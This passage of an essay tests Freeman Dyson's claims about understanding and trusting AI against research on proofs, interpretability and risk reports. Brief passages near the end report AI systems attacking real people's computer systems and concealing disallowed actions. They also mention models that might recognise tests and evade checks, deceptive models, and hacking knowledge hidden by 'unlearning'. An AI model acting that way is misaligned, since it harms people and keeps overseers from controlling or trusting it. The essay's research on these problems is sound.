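| Sub-cubic | The full explanation of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The full explanation, with cruder estimates | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Making the proof another 16 times shorter weakens the guarantee by 25 more points, and some equally short proofs guaranteed practically nothing. Because some shortcuts do work, the network is not its own simplest description in any useful sense. A better explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. Among short proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for the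 networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations by converting each one into a proof and measuring how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it takes.

Some evidence also supports Dyson. The attention mechanism multiplies several tables of numbers together, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each table with a simpler approximation. The small errors this introduced mostly cancel out in practice, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. This is close to von Neumann's conjecture, at the scale of a few thousand parameters.

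Large models cannot be checked by brute force, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Gross and colleagues studied single-layer networks that lacked several components of larger models, on a task with a known right answer. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases.

### What Anthropic proved about software

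Gross and Agrawal also took part in a much larger effort to prove things about ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, calls them too expensive for almost everyone. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

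The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic turned the existing tests into theorems. For 239 entry points, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

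A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in all, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is 33 lines of proof for each instruction, so Dyson was right that a formal treatment can make things more complicated. But the kernel of Rocq, a proof-checking system, checks every step, so nobody has to read those lines or trust Claude, a system far more complicated than any of the libraries. A long proof from an untrusted author is as reliable as a short one if the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one.

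However, the theorem does not rule out other bugs in the libraries, as EconoTimes points out. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. OpenNET adds that it does not cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware. Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs during the work, so some of the proofs apply to repaired versions of the code, and it found no proof for some targets.

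A specification can also differ from what it is meant to describe. OpenNET reports a related experiment in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of Python's rules. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95 percent of them, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. Testing, rather than the proof, showed how well the formal account matched the Python that people use. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally that now that AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but the experiment supports their claim.

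"Does not crash" is easy to specify, and hardly anyone disputes that it is desirable. Nobody has a comparable specification of "good". Anthropic's method might one day prove that the program running a language model never crashes. But a general proof of that kind would cover only the code that does the arithmetic, and the model's conduct depends on its parameters. The proof would still hold if somebody swapped in the parameters of a model trained to deceive its users. The proofs by Gross and colleagues do concern parameters, but so far only in tiny networks whose task has a precise definition.

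Dyson is therefore right, for now, that nobody can prove an advanced AI to be good. But he overstates the case by treating faith and proof as mutually exclusive, because people can prove some properties of a system and take others on trust. The complexity in his second law is also only part of the obstacle, since even a complete and readable description of an AI would not settle what the AI must do to count as good.

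## The third law: can an intelligent system be understood?

Dyson's third law makes one claim, that nothing is both understandable and intelligent. Its two halves, "if it is understandable, it is not intelligent" and "if it is intelligent, it is not understandable", are contrapositives, so they are true in exactly the same cases.

Judging by its wording, the law rests on Dyson's assumption that intelligence requires more complexity than people can understand. Better tools for studying complicated systems could refute him by raising the level of complexity people can understand. A simple system that turned out to be intelligent could also refute him, by showing that intelligence requires less complexity than he supposed.

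### Four meanings of "understand"

If understanding a system means knowing the procedure that produced it, the law is false for any intelligent system that people have trained. The engineers who build a language model know its architecture, its training data and the rule that adjusts its parameters. But they can know all this without knowing what the model has learned.

If understanding means predicting behavior, whether an intelligent system can be understood depends on how exact the prediction has to be. A chess player can be sure that a strong program will win without being able to guess its next move. A simplified model that merges states irrelevant to the question may be enough to predict what people care about. For a large network, the only known way to predict every output exactly is to run it.

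Understanding a system can also mean explaining what its internal parts do and how they combine to produce its behavior. Interpretability research attempts this for trained neural networks, and its results are the best test of the law.

The law is most plausible if understanding means grasping the whole system at once, since nobody can hold billions of parameters in mind. But nobody can grasp an airliner or Windows 95 that way either, so on this reading the law has little to do with intelligence. Engineers understand an airliner because it divides into parts, and somebody understands each part. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether a trained network divides up in a similar way.

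The economist Friedrich Hayek anticipated the law in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology. He regarded the mind as an apparatus for classifying things, and explanation as a kind of classification. He argued that such an apparatus must be more complex than the objects it classifies, because it has to represent all the ways in which they can differ. It follows that a brain can never fully explain itself or anything equally complex, although it can explain the general principle on which brains work.

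Hayek's limit depends on who is explaining. It allows a person to explain an intelligent machine simpler than a brain, and it does not settle how much a group of people with computers could explain together. Dyson's law has no such exceptions, which makes it easier to refute.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

The closest thing to a mathematical version of the law comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg put no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

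For any such predictor, there is a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor at each step and outputting the opposite of its guess. The program needs only a few instructions besides the copy, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is at most slightly greater than the predictor's. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly *n* bits. Legg also showed that some predictors only slightly more complex than this can learn all of these sequences.

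The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a similar conflict in Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). No computable prediction method can learn everything computable. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory is short and elegant and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out.

Legg's other main result is that, beyond some value of *n*, a consistent set of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The argument follows Chaitin's, with predictors in place of strings. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print a predictor more complex than the program itself, which is impossible. Legg estimated that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, about a line or two of plain text.

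Together these results resemble Dyson's third law, since powerful predictors are complicated and, beyond a certain point, nobody can prove how powerful they are. But the same paper describes a short but very powerful predictor. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and copies the next symbol from the first program that fits the data. It eventually learns every sequence whose first *n* symbols some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The sequences that require a complicated predictor take longer than that to generate, more than 10³⁰ steps for 100 symbols, so they are practically impossible to compute. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that intelligence in the real world has to be complicated.

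Anyone can understand how this short predictor works, but nobody could run it for more than a few dozen symbols. Legg suggested that a more realistic theory would restrict the predictor's resources and consider how quickly it learns. Nobody yet knows whether a simple system could be intelligent with a practical amount of computation.

Training a neural network is a practical way to get a complicated predictor from a short rule. The rule for adjusting the parameters fits on a page, but when engineers apply it to trillions of words of text, it produces a network with billions of parameters whose values nobody chose individually. Much of the network's complexity comes from that text.

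### Reading neural networks

A neuron in such a network is a unit that combines many inputs into one number, its activation. Researchers long found neurons hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

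Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train networks that are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the strengths of the connections, to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

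The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention mechanism copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit, for closing nested lists, estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict a failure that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

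Researchers measured the interpretability of sparse models by the size of their circuits, and capability by how well the models predict code. Among models of the same size, sparser ones have smaller circuits but make worse predictions, which looks like a mild form of Dyson's law. But a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both measures, so the trade-off is not fixed.

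Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models.

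In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that ordinary networks were never as tangled as they seemed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers who found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and he now thinks they misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

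Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to neurons whose functions expanded from one pattern to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained an old image model with a modernized architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In its last layer, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function. If he is even roughly right, some of the evidence for Dyson's law came from poor tools and architectures.

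Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name John in response to both a password cracker (John the Ripper) and a question about the Gospels (John wrote the fourth), a mixture that looks arbitrary if the neuron's output is ignored. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

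### What single neurons leave unexplained

A network can have legible parts and still be too large to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert-neuron activations in one language model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when the same rise in loss was allowed. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many interacting parts for anyone to follow.

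AI agents can do some of the work of understanding a model. Tigges and colleagues had agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model then used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. The researchers concede that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. Tests like this one let people check descriptions they did not write, but describing every part does not explain how the parts work together.

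Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its activations, on the theory that each direction stands for a concept. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found pairs of vectors that each steer a model toward one task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated one. Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), thinks neurons are probably not in superposition, but expects to find something like it in the residual stream, the running total through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. If so, even if the neurons themselves are not in superposition, the information passing between them is compressed and remains hard to read.

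Explanations also have to hold in situations that nobody has tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behavior before it appeared. A description of what a neuron does on ordinary text may not cover the rare case that matters. The bracket-counting circuit shows that such anticipation is possible, but only for a small model and a simple task.

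Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is nearly von Neumann's conjecture. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not put into words. This change suggests that the team doesn't expect to reach full understanding soon enough, but it isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible.

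Researchers can explain the mechanisms of small networks and of particular behaviors, so the law is false in those cases. No one has explained a large language model as a whole. The progress of the past year makes it harder to believe that intelligence itself prevents such an explanation, though size still might.

### The loophole

Dyson's loophole undermines a comforting conclusion that people might draw from the third law, that machines cannot become intelligent until somebody understands intelligence. Strictly speaking, the loophole is not an exception to the law, which does not cover building intelligent systems.

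In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) defend something close to that comforting view. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a person in a natural and social environment, and they hold that nobody can model such a system adequately, so no program can reproduce it. They share Dyson's doubts about formal descriptions of complex systems but draw the opposite conclusion.

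Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins half the time has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Machine learning assumes that new cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so success on past data does not guarantee success in the future.

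However, the gamble is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not so simple, but then they need a reason other than non-ergodicity to think that nobody can model those systems well enough. A model that learns from a limited past may also still work, even without a guarantee. Human brains learn from a limited past too, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains cope with new situations.

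They have a stronger reply to people who propose to simulate a brain from the laws of physics. The simulation would need the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. But Dyson's loophole requires only a process that produces something intelligent, not a copy of a brain, and evolution produced intelligence without a model.

Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss the benchmark scores of current AI. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. They also cite evidence that some models had seen the answers in training. They concede that bad benchmarks are not evidence that machine intelligence is impossible. Their objection also doesn't apply to Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, because those proofs were new and a proof checker verified every step. No one had to write down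 a theory of how experts find proofs before Claude could find them.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a proof has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a war. Yet AI systems now act outside settings with fixed rules, and not always as their makers intended. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, which Anthropic's researchers then had to investigate as they would an accident. This supports Dyson's claim that people can build capable systems first and look for explanations later, though it does not establish that machines will match people at everything.

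Dyson expected the loophole to lead to analog machines without programs. Today's trained models run on digital hardware, but they fit fairly well with his description of analog computing, in which the complexity lies in the connections rather than the code.

### Between faith and proof

Dyson allows only two ways to trust an AI, faith and proof, but most trust in technology relies on neither. For example, a drug regulator has no proof that a medicine is safe, but it can demand trials and withdraw approval if patients fall ill.

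Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to make a case of this intermediate kind for the company's own models. It divides the question of whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe into separate claims with graded conclusions. For example, it argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the harm.

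Several pieces of weak evidence can make a strong case, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three checks would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only once in 125 times. If one cause defeats them all, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, all three may still miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations of its case.

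METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

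METR had access to much more internal data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers who can accept a conclusion while disputing the evidence for it are not relying on faith, though outsiders still have to trust that the company showed the reviewers what mattered.

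Dyson's worry still applies to the risk assessment by Jurkovic and colleagues. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, so other evidence will have to replace it.

Some of that evidence could come from inside the networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had altered, but they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples at detecting harmful text.
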